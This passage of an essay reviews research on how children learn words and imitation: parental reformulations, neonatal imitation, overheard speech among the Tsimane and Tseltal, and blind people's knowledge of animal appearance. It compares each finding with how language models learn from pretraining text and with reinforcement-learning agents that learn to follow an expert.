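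How serious the noise is depends on the kind of reply. Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky (2022), in *Of mouses and mans*, searched recordings of 223 children for eight irregular plurals such as "mice" and "feet". Parents repeated the child's word after 34.1% of correct plurals and 16.1% of incorrect ones. At these rates, a child who had no idea whether "mouses" was right, and went only by whether parents repeated it, would have to say it about 36 times, on average, to become 95% sure that it was wrong. Reformulations are much more useful. Parents reformulated 27.3% of the errors and none of the correct plurals, so a child would get a reliable correction for about one in four mistakes.

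The perfect reliability is partly due to the choice of irregular plurals. A parent has no other plural to offer when a child says "mice", but can reword a correct sentence in many ways. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger for sentences than for plurals.

It is also unclear how much children use these corrections. In the recordings that Waller and colleagues searched, children were twice as likely to repeat their error after a reformulation as to adopt the correct form. In earlier experiments, however, Matthew Saxton taught children invented irregular verbs and found that they learned better when an adult reformulated their attempts than when the adult said the correct form first, though these children knew they were supposed to be learning new words.

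Waller and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary conversation. Three- and four-year-olds played a counting game over Zoom that required them to use plurals like "geese" and "snowmen". In one group, the experimenter reformulated the children's errors. In the other, the experimenter used the correct plural before the child spoke and gave no feedback afterwards. At first, the children got about 65% of the plurals wrong. Those who heard the correct word first made reliably fewer errors by the end, while those who got reformulations did not. However, the difference between the groups was not significant. From all their experiments, the researchers concluded that saying a wrong form makes children more likely to say it again, and that corrections can offset this in some situations.

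### The error signal in pretraining

In an exchange based on an example from Waller and colleagues, a child points at a picture book and says "Mouses!" The mother smiles, moves the book closer and says "Yes, those are mice!" The child says "Mice."

A transcript records the words and their order, so a reader can see that the mother changed "mouses" to "mice" and that the child adopted the change. It leaves out the picture, the pointing, the smile and the moving of the book. Unless someone timed the recording, it also leaves out how quickly the mother replied, which was the only thing Goldstein varied. Ordinary spelling doesn't show how clearly the child pronounced "mice", and Goldstein measured improvements of that kind.

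A model that trains on this transcript gets an error signal at every word, and that signal covers every word in its vocabulary. The model computes a score for each vocabulary word and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the penalty with respect to a word's score is p − 1 for the word that came next and p for every other word, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the penalty. Suppose the word after "Yes, those are" is "mice," and the model gave "mice" a probability of 0.30 and "mouses" 0.20. The slopes are −0.70 and 0.20, so training raises the score of "mice" and lowers the score of "mouses" by a smaller amount.

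The model thus gets evidence against "mouses" without saying the word or being corrected. Children may learn in a similar way. Ramscar et al. (2013) argue that children learn from the difference between what they expect and what happens. A child who sees several mice and expects to hear "mouses" learns from hearing "mice" instead. This could explain why the children in Waller's counting game improved after hearing the correct plural first. Learning from wrong expectations is also the closest resemblance between pretraining and what a child does.

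However, as in the example of seals with gills, training also raises the score of "mouses" when the model reaches the child's first word. The model can learn from the surrounding text that children say "mouses" and mothers answer "mice", but the loss does not distinguish the mistake from the correction.

| Signal | How often it comes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver's response to a baby's sounds | After 30–50% of vocalisations (Diprossimo and colleagues) or 50–60% (The Sector) | A sound the baby made |
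| Parent's reformulation | After 27.3% of errors in irregular plurals (Waller and colleagues) | A word the child said |
| Pretraining loss | At every token | The model's prediction of a word someone else wrote |

A model in pretraining is in some ways like a yoked baby, because the replies it receives do not depend on its own behaviour. But the yoked babies got smiles timed to another baby's sounds without hearing that baby, whereas the transcript contains both sides of the conversation, so a model can learn from it how mothers respond to what children say. Because the model does not interact with anyone during pretraining, it cannot learn how people respond to its own output.

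The lack of replies in pretraining matters less for learning to produce words than the babbling experiments might suggest. A baby has to find the right movements by trying, and a well-timed response may help with that. A language model reads and writes tokens, so when it learns to predict "mice" it also learns to produce it. The more important thing it misses is information about whether an utterance worked. When a child looking at a picture book wrongly says "mouses" and his mother moves the book closer anyway, he learns that the word was good enough to get him a better look at the mice. Some researchers now try to supply this kind of feedback by having small models talk to a simulated caregiver, but the pretraining loss doesn't include it.

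## How watching an action becomes performing it

A language model that has learned to predict a word can also write it, but a child who has watched an adult wave may still be unable to wave back. To wave, the child has to send commands to its own arm muscles, and seeing the adult's arm move doesn't show what those commands are. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem, which *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* describes as the question of how an imitator comes to link what it sees or hears with a matching movement.

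Some actions are harder than others for babies to match to their own movements. Babies can see their own hands, so they can compare their wave with an adult's, and they can hear their own voices, but they cannot see their own faces. A baby who sticks out its tongue feels the movement but has never seen what it looks like from the front, which is why most of the argument about whether imitation is inborn has been about faces.

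### Do newborns imitate?

In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns imitate facial gestures. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, with six infants 12 to 17 days old. An adult showed each infant a blank face for 90 seconds, then stuck out the tongue, opened the mouth or pushed out the lips four times in 15 seconds, and gave the infant 20 seconds to respond. Six students who did not know which gesture the infant had seen watched the videos and ranked the gestures by how likely it was that the infant was copying them. Meltzoff and Moore concluded from the rankings that the infants were imitating. The result was very influential despite the small sample. If newborns can copy facial gestures without ever having seen their own faces, they must be born with a solution to the correspondence problem, which is how to match an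 action they see to the movements that produce it.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, ran a much larger test. They showed 106 infants eleven displays for a minute each, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Nine were human gestures: four with the face, two with the hands and three sounds. The other two, a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening, were objects that moved a little like a face. The researchers could therefore compare how often infants stuck out their tongues when an adult did so with how often they did it during the other ten displays.

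Oostenbroek and colleagues tested infants on nine gestures at four ages, which gave 36 chances to find imitation. In 14 of these, infants made the gesture significantly more often when they saw it than when they saw at least one other display, but in none of the 36 did they make it significantly more often than in response to every other display. Many earlier studies had compared tongue protrusion only with mouth opening. Using that comparison, Oostenbroek and colleagues would have found imitation at one week and nine weeks, but when they compared tongue protrusion with a happy face, they found no effect at any age. Over the whole nine weeks, infants stuck out their tongues more when they saw an adult do it than when they saw a box or a hand, but no more than when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. Lively faces may make babies stick out their tongues, though adults making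 sounds had no such effect.

Meltzoff and twelve other researchers blamed the study's negative result on its methods, and they concluded from a reanalysis of the data that the infants had imitated. Oostenbroek's group called that reanalysis "statistically liberal" in *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020). Nagy, Pilling and colleagues filmed 42 babies in their first three days of life and reported in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019) that the babies copied tongue protrusion, a head tilt and two finger gestures.

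Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 effects from 26 papers in *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (2021) and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations in favour of imitation. They tested thirteen differences in method that earlier reviewers had thought important, such as how long the adult made the gesture, but none explained why the results varied so much. The results did vary with the research group that ran the study. Six of sixteen groups consistently found imitation, and the others did not. The least precise studies also reported the largest effects, a pattern that appears when small studies with negative results go unpublished.

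Davis and colleagues allow that the successful groups may be using an effective method that nobody has written down. I think publication bias and flexible analysis are more likely explanations, because the effect did not appear in the study with the most controls. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first appear at six to eight months, which would fit Sutton's claim that infants spend their first six months without examples to copy.

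### Adults who copy babies

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks babies learn by association to match the facial movements they see to the ones they feel themselves making, rather than being born with this ability. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes her model, in which a baby forms links between the sight of an action and the experience of performing it. Babies can form these links for hand movements by watching their own hands, but for facial movements they need a mirror or another person. Suppose a baby opens its mouth and its father opens his in reply. The baby sees an open mouth just as it is sending the command to open its own. If this happens often enough, the sight of an open mouth will start to activate the command.

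Unlike the smiles and touches in Goldstein's babbling experiment, a reply of this kind shows the baby what its own movement looks like.

Essler, Becher and colleagues (2023) followed mothers and infants for a year in *Longitudinal evidence that infants develop their imitation abilities by being imitated*. The more a mother imitated her infant at 14 months, the better the infant imitated others at 18 months. Infants whose mothers had responded more sensitively to them at six months also imitated better at 18 months, and the mothers' imitation partly explained this link. Markus Paulus, a psychologist who worked on the study, concludes in LMU's *Origin of cultural learning* that the ability to imitate is itself a product of cultural learning.

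These mothers were not assigned to imitate more or less, however, so the link could have other causes. A child who enjoys copying games may prompt more of them, and mothers share genes with their children. *The role of sensorimotor experience in the development of mimicry in infancy* (de Klerk, Lamy-Yang and Southgate, 2018) found a more specific link in four-month-olds. Infants whose mothers often copied their facial expressions showed more activity in their own facial muscles when they watched someone else's face. The mothers' copying of faces did not predict how much the infants mimicked hand movements. If the link arose because some families were more sociable than others, the infants should have mimicked hands more as well, so this result favours Heyes's account.

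On Heyes's account, children need other people first to learn how to copy and then to provide actions to copy. They have to learn how to copy from someone who responds to them, even if they later copy strangers who take no notice. A language model doesn't need this kind of help before it can learn from text.

### Finishing what an adult only tried to do

Older infants do more than match movements. In 1995, Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to pull apart a small toy dumbbell but failed each time because a hand slipped off the end. When the infants got the toy, they pulled it apart about as often as infants who had seen an adult succeed, and far more often than infants who had only seen an adult handle it. In a second experiment, infants who watched a mechanical device with pincers make the same slipping movements seldom pulled the dumbbell apart.

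Meltzoff took this as evidence that the infants understood what the adult was trying to do. Heyes and others have proposed a simpler explanation, in which a failed attempt draws attention to the parts of the toy that matter and the infant works out the rest. In either case, the infants performed an action they had not seen. They needed to know how to pull with their own hands, but not to match the adult's movements, which would have meant letting a hand slip.

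Pretraining on a written account of the same scene would make the model more likely to write that the hand slipped. It might also learn from other stories that people who tug at the ends of a toy want to pull it apart. But if most stories of this kind ended in failure, the model would learn to end them in failure too.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that human imitation and pretraining work by entirely different mechanisms. His argument goes roughly as follows:

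1. In pretraining, a model that observes the letter "a" in some context becomes more likely to output "a" in that context.
2. People's brains learn from observation by predicting sights and sounds, but people act by sending commands to their muscles. There is no straightforward way to translate one into the other.
3. So when people imitate, they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and what they want ultimately comes from reward signals in the brain.
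4. People therefore copy selectively. If someone you admire takes up skateboarding, you are more likely to try it, and if someone you despise takes it up, you are less likely to.
5. A machine that learned the way a brain does would not take on human behaviour just by observing humans.

To illustrate the third step, Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed stand in a queue for a few minutes and get ice cream, and nobody minds. An observer with no social instincts would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but would join the queue only if they already wanted some. Most people also have an urge to fit in, so Ahmed's presence may make the queue more or less attractive to them. Byrnes credits pretraining with almost all of what current language models can do, but expects future AI to learn mainly from reward and fears that it would treat people the way the first observer treats Ahmed.

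The first step is correct. A program can make a model write by picking each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. In the earlier example, a small change doubled the probability of "holes" after "Seals breathe through", so the model would write "holes" twice as often there.

This works because the data are text, so the model never has to work out how the writer's fingers moved. The correspondence problem returns when the learner has to move a body. A model that learned to predict videos of people cooking could generate more of them, but it would not produce the commands needed to move a robot's arm. According to *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, conventional imitation learning avoids the problem by having people demonstrate the task on the learner's own body, for example by steering the robot remotely. The robot then gets a record of the commands themselves,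 much as a language model gets a record of the words.

Byrnes's third step is weaker, because it combines why people copy with how they can. Someone can want to skateboard without knowing which muscles to use. The associations Heyes describes could explain how people copy without requiring any reward, and they could also produce some copying that nobody wants. De Klerk and colleagues describe everyday mimicry as often automatic and unconscious. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because he allows for unconscious motives, but it is hard to think of a case of copying that would. His account fits deliberate learning better, since someone like a young seal hunter who stands for hours over a breathing hole clearly has a motive.

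Predicting words and producing them may be closely connected in people, as they are in language models. In *An integrated theory of language production and comprehension* (2013), Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that listeners covertly imitate the speaker and predict what comes next with the system they use to plan their own speech. But on this theory people rely on their ability to speak when they predict speech, whereas a language model can write because it has learned to predict text. To imitate covertly, a listener must also already know which of their own speech movements would make the sounds they hear, which babies have to learn, partly by babbling. Even when listeners can predict the end of a sentence, they usually don't say it aloud.

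Byrnes is right that pretraining turns observation into behaviour more directly than anything in human learning does, but his claim that all human imitation comes from reward is much less certain.

### Agents that learn to follow an expert

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built programs that copy to earn reward. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents, which are programs that act in an environment, to navigate simulated landscapes. Each landscape contained several coloured spheres that the agent had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. The agent gained a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each wrong one. The order could run in either direction, so the chance of guessing it with n spheres was 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

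During training, the agent shared the landscape with an expert, a scripted bot that knew the order. The agent got no reward for copying the expert. It could sense where the expert went but not what commands the expert used, so it had to work out for itself which commands would take it to the same places.

Besides the expert, the training had four main ingredients. The agent had a memory that lasted through each episode. The expert vanished and reappeared at random, so remembering the route helped the agent. The agent also had to predict where the expert was, an extra training task that made it attend to the expert. The landscapes grew larger, bumpier and more cluttered as the agent improved. Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the ingredients in turn to see which mattered.

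| Missing from training | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert | The agent scored zero and learned to avoid the spheres |
| Memory | The agent scored zero |
| Signal to attend to the expert | The agent scored zero and treated the expert as background |
| Expert's disappearances | The agent could follow but could not carry on alone |
| Gradual increase in difficulty | The agent did much worse in complex landscapes |

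To measure how much an agent had learned from the expert, the researchers defined a cultural transmission score:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, leaves halfway through, or is absent. Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that can only follow might score 20 with the expert present throughout, 10 if the expert leaves halfway and 0 alone, which gives a CT of 0.75. An agent that remembers the route would score 20, 20 and 0, for a CT of 1. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT of 0.

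In a small, empty landscape that never got harder, the agents went through four stages. They wandered at first, then learned to follow the expert, and CT rose to 0.75. Next they learned to remember the route, and CT approached 1. In the last stage, CT fell back towards 0 while their scores kept rising, because they had learned to find the order themselves by testing spheres, and then to complete the route more efficiently than the expert. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to experiment like this.

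This resembles Patel's description of a learner that copies first and later improves through experience. The order differs from that of AI development, though, since these agents learned from reward from the start and began copying because it increased their reward.

The researchers also tested their best agent on new tasks with a human expert. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that the agent's cultural transmission (CT) score reached 0.85 on tasks with four spheres and no obstacles, and was lower with five. Each order of visiting the spheres worked equally well in both directions, but the agent went the same way round as the expert on every lap it completed in 1,000 trials.

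The human expert in the scored tests was a recording. A member of the team had played each task alone, and the researchers replayed the route with a figure the agent couldn't bump into. The scripted bots didn't adapt to the agent either. Like the toddlers who watched a recording of someone else's video call, the agent got no response from its demonstrators, but it could try the route itself and find out at once whether it earned points. The experiment suggests that a learner can learn a lot from a demonstrator who never responds to it, provided it can act in the same world and see the results.

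The result is less impressive as a solution to the correspondence problem, because the agent only had to go where the expert went and never had to match limb movements. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks needed no fine motor control and that their only human demonstrator came from their own team. They also say they don't know whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or just a path on the ground.

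The agent also copied much less selectively than Byrnes's skateboarder. When the expert took a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept to that route after the expert had gone, even though it lost points for wrong spheres. The researchers attribute this to its training, in which the experts had almost always been right, and suggest including some bad ones. A learner that copies because it was rewarded for copying may therefore keep doing so when it shouldn't.

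### Newer models of social learning

Later work has not always found that watching an expert helps. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, put agents in a game like Minecraft, where players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Agents that could see a trained expert had a cultural transmission score of −0.056, or −0.010 with an extra training signal like the one some earlier agents had needed. Neither score was distinguishable from zero. But agents that could not see the expert averaged 15.44 achievements per episode, compared with 15.84 for the expert. Even an agent that matched the expert perfectly would have scored only about 0.03 for cultural transmission, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit.

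In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated simpler learners that searched a grid with walls for rewards. The learners searched with an expert present for ten rounds, then alone for ten. Some tended to move towards the expert. Others added a bonus to the value of any move they saw the expert make. None tried to work out what the expert knew or wanted.

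Learners that moved towards an expert beat solitary learners while the expert was there, whether or not they also built a map of where each move led. After the expert left, those without a map did worse than the solitary learners, while those with one kept improving and ended up performing best. Their maps also came to resemble the expert's, because following the expert had taken them to the places its map covered. For these learners, copying was useful largely because it changed what they experienced for themselves.

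The learners that added a bonus valued a move more after seeing the expert make it, which is a simple version of what Byrnes thinks social instincts do for people. But Keßler and colleagues gave them the expert's moves as up, down, left or right. Those were also the only moves the learners could make, so, as with text, there was no correspondence problem to solve.

People can also get round the problem by talking, since someone who is told that the red blocks in a game are deadly can avoid them without having seen anyone touch one. In *Language and Experience* (2025), Cédric Colas and colleagues gave human players and simulated learners written advice about ten simple video games. The simulated learners looked for a set of rules that would explain both the advice and what happened when they played. They interpreted the advice using a pretrained language model, which estimated how likely a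 player who believed those rules would be to give that advice. The advice helped both people and simulated learners avoid dangerous objects and make important discoveries sooner.

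## Learning from language without conversation or without sight

The players who read that red blocks were deadly could also see the blocks and try the game, while a model in pretraining has only the words. No child has learned a language from words alone, but some people grow up without something that normally accompanies them, such as conversation or sight. In some communities adults seldom talk to young children, a few children have picked up a language mostly from a screen, and people born blind learn about colour without seeing it.

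### Children who mostly overhear

The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, who farm, fish and hunt, say very little to babies. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) calculated how little, using records that anthropologists had made in six villages. Every half hour, an observer noted up to two things each person present was doing, and with whom. The observers were recording all kinds of behaviour, so they had no special reason to look for speech to children.

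In 18 of 1,546 observations of Tsimane infants under one, someone was talking to the infant. That is 1.2%, or about 0.7 minutes per hour of daylight. The figure stayed below one minute per hour for children up to the age of four. Other people in the same places at the same times were spoken to for about four minutes per hour, as were children aged eight to eleven, so the Tsimane talk to one another much more than they talk to young children.

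The true figure for infants may be higher. The method left out speech to a group that included the infant, and an observer who could write down only two activities might miss a passing remark. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, cite a maximum of about 4.8 minutes an hour for young Tsimane children, based on audio recordings. Estimates also depend on which speech researchers count as heard. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, found that their estimate of all the speech around Tsimane children quadrupled when they included background and overlapping voices.

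Cristia and colleagues measured what children heard, but not how well they learned to talk. Casillas and colleagues studied both in ten Tseltal Mayan children, aged two months to three years, in a farming village in southern Mexico. They recorded audio of each child's day, and a small camera took a picture every 30 seconds to help them work out who was talking to whom. In randomly chosen clips, people spoke to the child for 3.63 minutes an hour, about a third of the figure for North American children, and to somebody else for 21.05 minutes. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* (2025) gives similar figures for speech to children among the Shipibo-Konibo of Peru (3.9 minutes) and speakers of Yélî Dnye in Papua New Guinea (3.1).

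Even so, the Tseltal children started talking at about the usual ages. Western children typically begin producing syllables like "ba" at around seven months, say their first words at about a year and combine words soon after 18 months. Among the Tseltal infants, speech-like sounds rose from 9% of vocalisations before six months to 58% between ten and fourteen months, compared with about 60% for American one-year-olds. All five children aged 14 months or more combined words.

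These measures are rough, because ten children provide only one or two at each age and the date of a child's first word does not show how many other words the child knows. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports a more direct test, which tracked where 21 Tseltal infants looked when they heard a word. The infants were about 11 months old on average, could not yet walk and spent most of the day on their mothers' backs. They recognised common nouns, and in a second experiment infants also knew greetings they could only have overheard.

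In *Talking to children matters*, Weisleder and Fernald (2013) report a result that seems to point the other way. They recorded 29 toddlers from poorer Spanish-speaking families at home for a day each. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Talking Directly to Toddlers Strengthens Their Language Skills*, one toddler heard more than 12,000 words addressed to them that day and another heard 670. Five months later, at 24 months, the toddlers who had heard more of this speech had larger vocabularies and recognised familiar words faster. The amount of speech they had overheard did not predict the size of their vocabularies.

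Both results can be right, because a child can begin to talk on time and still know fewer words than other children. Casillas and colleagues cite a study of Yucatec Mayan children, who also hear little speech addressed to them. Those who heard more varied speech of this kind at age two knew more words a year later. Casillas said in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech* that her results "do not mean that child-directed speech doesn't matter". Hearing little of it may also put people at a lasting disadvantage. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* reports that Tsimane children and adults were worse at repeating made-up words than people in earlier studies elsewhere, though the researchers warn that the groups may differ in many other ways.

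Weisleder and Fernald's result is a correlation, and toddlers who talk more may get adults to talk to them more. But if speech addressed to the child does help, a likely reason is that it tends to be about what the child is already paying attention to.

We also don't know how much the Tseltal children learned by overhearing. Casillas and colleagues doubt that overhearing was their main source of language. The children heard the most talk between other people when they were youngest, several people often spoke at once, and nobody knows how much of it the children listened to. Short bursts of conversation may have mattered more. In the liveliest clips of the day, people spoke to the child for 13.28 minutes an hour. Most speech to children came in the mornings, when the household was likely to be together and a familiar routine may have made it easier for the children to guess what people meant.

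*Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output* reviews laboratory experiments in which two-year-olds learned the names of objects by overhearing them, even while busy with something else. Children of about two did not learn verbs this way, but children of two and a half did.

Children may also have to learn that other people's conversations are worth listening to. Laura Shneidman, who studies Mayan children, told Scientific American about preliminary data in which American children remembered more from speech directed at them than from speech they overheard, while Mayan children remembered new information from both. She said the importance of speech being directed at the child varies by culture.

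Pretraining text is like overheard speech because people wrote it for other readers. The infants who knew the greetings are the best evidence here that a learner can pick up words from speech that isn't adapted to the learner. But an infant on its mother's back can see whom she is greeting and what she has in her hands. These infants also heard some speech addressed to them every day, so the Tseltal studies show that a child can start talking with little conversation, but not with none.

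### Languages learned from screens

In 1981 Sachs, Bard and Johnson described "Jim", a hearing boy whose parents were deaf. Jim got his English largely from television and spoke it abnormally until he had people to talk with. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* (Yusa, Kim and colleagues, 2017) cites this research as a case of parents who tried in vain to teach spoken English by television. "In vain" seems too strong, because Jim did speak some English. It is also hard to tell what about conversation helped him. People replied to what he said, but they probably also used simpler English about things in front of him, which could have helped even without the replies.

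In 2023 Kissine and colleagues discussed reports of autistic children who had learned a foreign language mainly from the internet. Many autistic children take less part in the shared gaze and turn-taking that help other children learn words. If those exchanges were essential, autistic children would be among the least likely to learn a language from a screen.

Researchers call this "unexpected bilingualism". *Screen language dominance*, a 2026 case study, is subtitled "my memory is completely English, but I speak Swedish". Most reported cases involve autistic children, but the case study cites evidence from Swedish preschools that non-autistic children may also use English in everyday communication. It concludes that there is not enough evidence to say that learning a language from screens is unique to autism. Few studies have examined how proficient non-autistic children can become this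 way.

These children may have done better than Jim partly because a child with a tablet can choose a video and replay it a hundred times. Jim watched broadcast television, which gave him less control than the zebra finches that could play their own recordings. But reports of unexpected bilingualism cover only children whose language surprised somebody. They do not show how many others watch just as much and learn little, which is the result we would expect from the video deficit.

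Some children seem to learn language from print. In *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do* (2025), the parents of ten autistic children and one other child said that reading had emerged without instruction, and attributed it to passive exposure. For fourteen autistic children, the first spoken word was the name of a letter or a word they had read. One parent said that their child "talked like a book". Of the children in this section, these are in the position closest to a language model's. But the evidence is parents' memories, and a parent who names the letters on a toy may not think of it as teaching.

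Adults can learn some grammar from recordings. Yusa and colleagues taught Japanese sign language to 46 Japanese adults in ten 80-minute classes over a month. About half had a deaf signer in the room, and the rest watched DVDs of those classes. The two groups did equally well at judging whether signed sentences were grammatical. In brain scans, only the group with the live signer showed increased activity in a region involved in grammar, and Yusa and colleagues concluded that communicative interaction is necessary for learning a second language. The equal test scores are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Like the Spanish students taught by video, these adults already knew a language.

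### What people born blind know about animals

Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue, and a blind four-year-old called Kelli knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. These research findings count against John Locke's earlier view that no amount of explanation would enable a blind person to understand colour. Locke suggested that a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take yellow to be a texture.

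A blind person could acquire such knowledge from language in at least two ways. They could remember what sighted people have said, for example that elephants are grey, or they could infer an animal's appearance from other facts, for example that a robin has feathers because it is a bird. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tried to distinguish the two in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. They asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

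If blind people mainly remember descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues therefore asked the sighted participants to label their piles, then calculated an index that is higher when people use fewer different words and agree on them.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting | How easily sighted people put it into words (index) |
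|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Sighted people described their colour piles in a word or two, such as "white" for polar bears, sheep and swans, but the blind participants' piles did not match theirs. Shape was the hardest to describe, yet the two groups agreed about it most. If the blind participants had relied on remembered descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people more about colour than about shape.

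The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30% said so of elephants, which is a sensible guess about a land mammal. Hardly any sighted participants agreed. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Such inferences sometimes gave blind participants the better answer. For example, 55% of them said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, compared with 20% of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

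The colour result has other possible explanations. People may seldom mention an animal's colour, even if they find it easy to name, but Kim and colleagues know of no evidence for this. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, blind people may rely on inference because they have few useful descriptions to remember. Either way, the furry hippos are good evidence of inference, since nobody is likely to have told the participants that hippos are furry.

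Touch could also explain part of the difference. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) notes that people can also learn about size and shape through senses other than sight. A blind person who hears that a giraffe has a long neck can connect this with necks and long things they have felt, but they have no comparable experience to connect with "white".

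Comparisons based on animals may overstate how much blind and sighted people differ. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups disagreed more about which birds or mammals are similar than about which places are similar. Sighted adults in industrial societies judge animals largely by how they look, while people who live closer to nature pay more attention to how animals behave.

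Children need far less language than models do, and some suggest that their eyes and other senses supply the missing data. The 2024 essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* objects that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. This is a good reason to doubt that sight explains the gap, but it does not show that the senses together are unimportant, because a blind child can still hear, touch and physically explore.

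### What models recover from text

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, bright colours would help one object do its job but not the other, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers.

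The blind participants' answers correlated with those of sighted people at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between two sighted groups. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of both blind and sighted people at 0.50. Both blind and sighted people gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and GPT-4 did so by about the same amount.

Sighted participants, blind participants and GPT-4 gave different kinds of explanations. A sighted participant said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that the books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one. Sighted people write most of the text that models learn from, so a model trained to predict it will learn to write as if it could see.

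Hauptman and colleagues think that blind people reason about why somebody would make an object colourful. They leave open whether GPT-4 does something similar or relies on its much larger store of text. But they suggest that blind people and GPT-4 learn in partly different ways, because the differences within pairs correlated between blind and sighted people (0.51) and between blind people and GPT-4 (0.60), but not significantly between sighted people and GPT-4 (0.23). With only 30 pairs, these correlations are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. GPT-4's further training after pretraining may also have affected its answers.

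However, Hauptman and colleagues describe earlier work on simple colour facts in which only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. GPT-4, by contrast, correctly answers that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. Smaller models sometimes say that bananas are green. People are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual, so a model that relies on how often words occur together can get the colour wrong. With enough text, a model can apparently overcome this problem.

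Xu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison, covering many features of human concepts. In such research, people rate words on scales, such as how pleasant a thing is or how strongly they experience it by touch, and a model gets the same instructions. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that models could learn from language alone about emotion and about how easily a word calls up a mental image. They did noticeably worse on features that depend on the senses or on movement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome this as a way to separate what people's concepts draw from language from what they draw from the senses.

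The comparison is useful, but a model's poor ratings do not prove that it lacks the knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a study in which models' ratings improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings, which contained no sights or smells. The models may have already had much of the relevant information and learned how people use the scale, or they may have learned something new about the words from the ratings.

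Models can also do well at rating concepts and still differ from people when they have to list a concept's properties themselves. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes a test in which 21 models did this. When people do it for abstract nouns, they say a good deal about the senses, feelings and other people. The models differed from people by a large and consistent margin, even though abstract concepts seem the most likely to be learnable from text. The researchers also found internal features in Google's Gemma models related to the senses, bodily states and social life. So a model can represent something about these experiences without mentioning them when a person would.

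Blind people do well without sight partly because they have other ways to find things out. A blind child can ask what a hippo's skin is like, touch a toy hippo and learn from the answer whether the question made sense. Tseltal infants hear little speech addressed to them but can watch the people they overhear, and even Jim could see what was happening on television. Even taken together, these cases don't show that a learner could manage without conversation, sight and touch all at once. A text-only model can make up for what it lacks only with more text. The axolotl example suggests that, for facts somebody has written down, this works better than the blind participants' results would lead us to expect.

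## Copying a finished object and copying how it was made

The young Polar Inuit who lost their elders in the epidemic knew what a kayak looked like but not how to build one. They had product information, which can be learned from a finished object, but they lacked process information, which comes from the sequence of steps that made it. Most text is also a finished product, without the notes, false starts and deletions that came before it. Several experiments have tested how much less people learn when they can see only the finished object, and the results differ a lot.

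### Fishing nets

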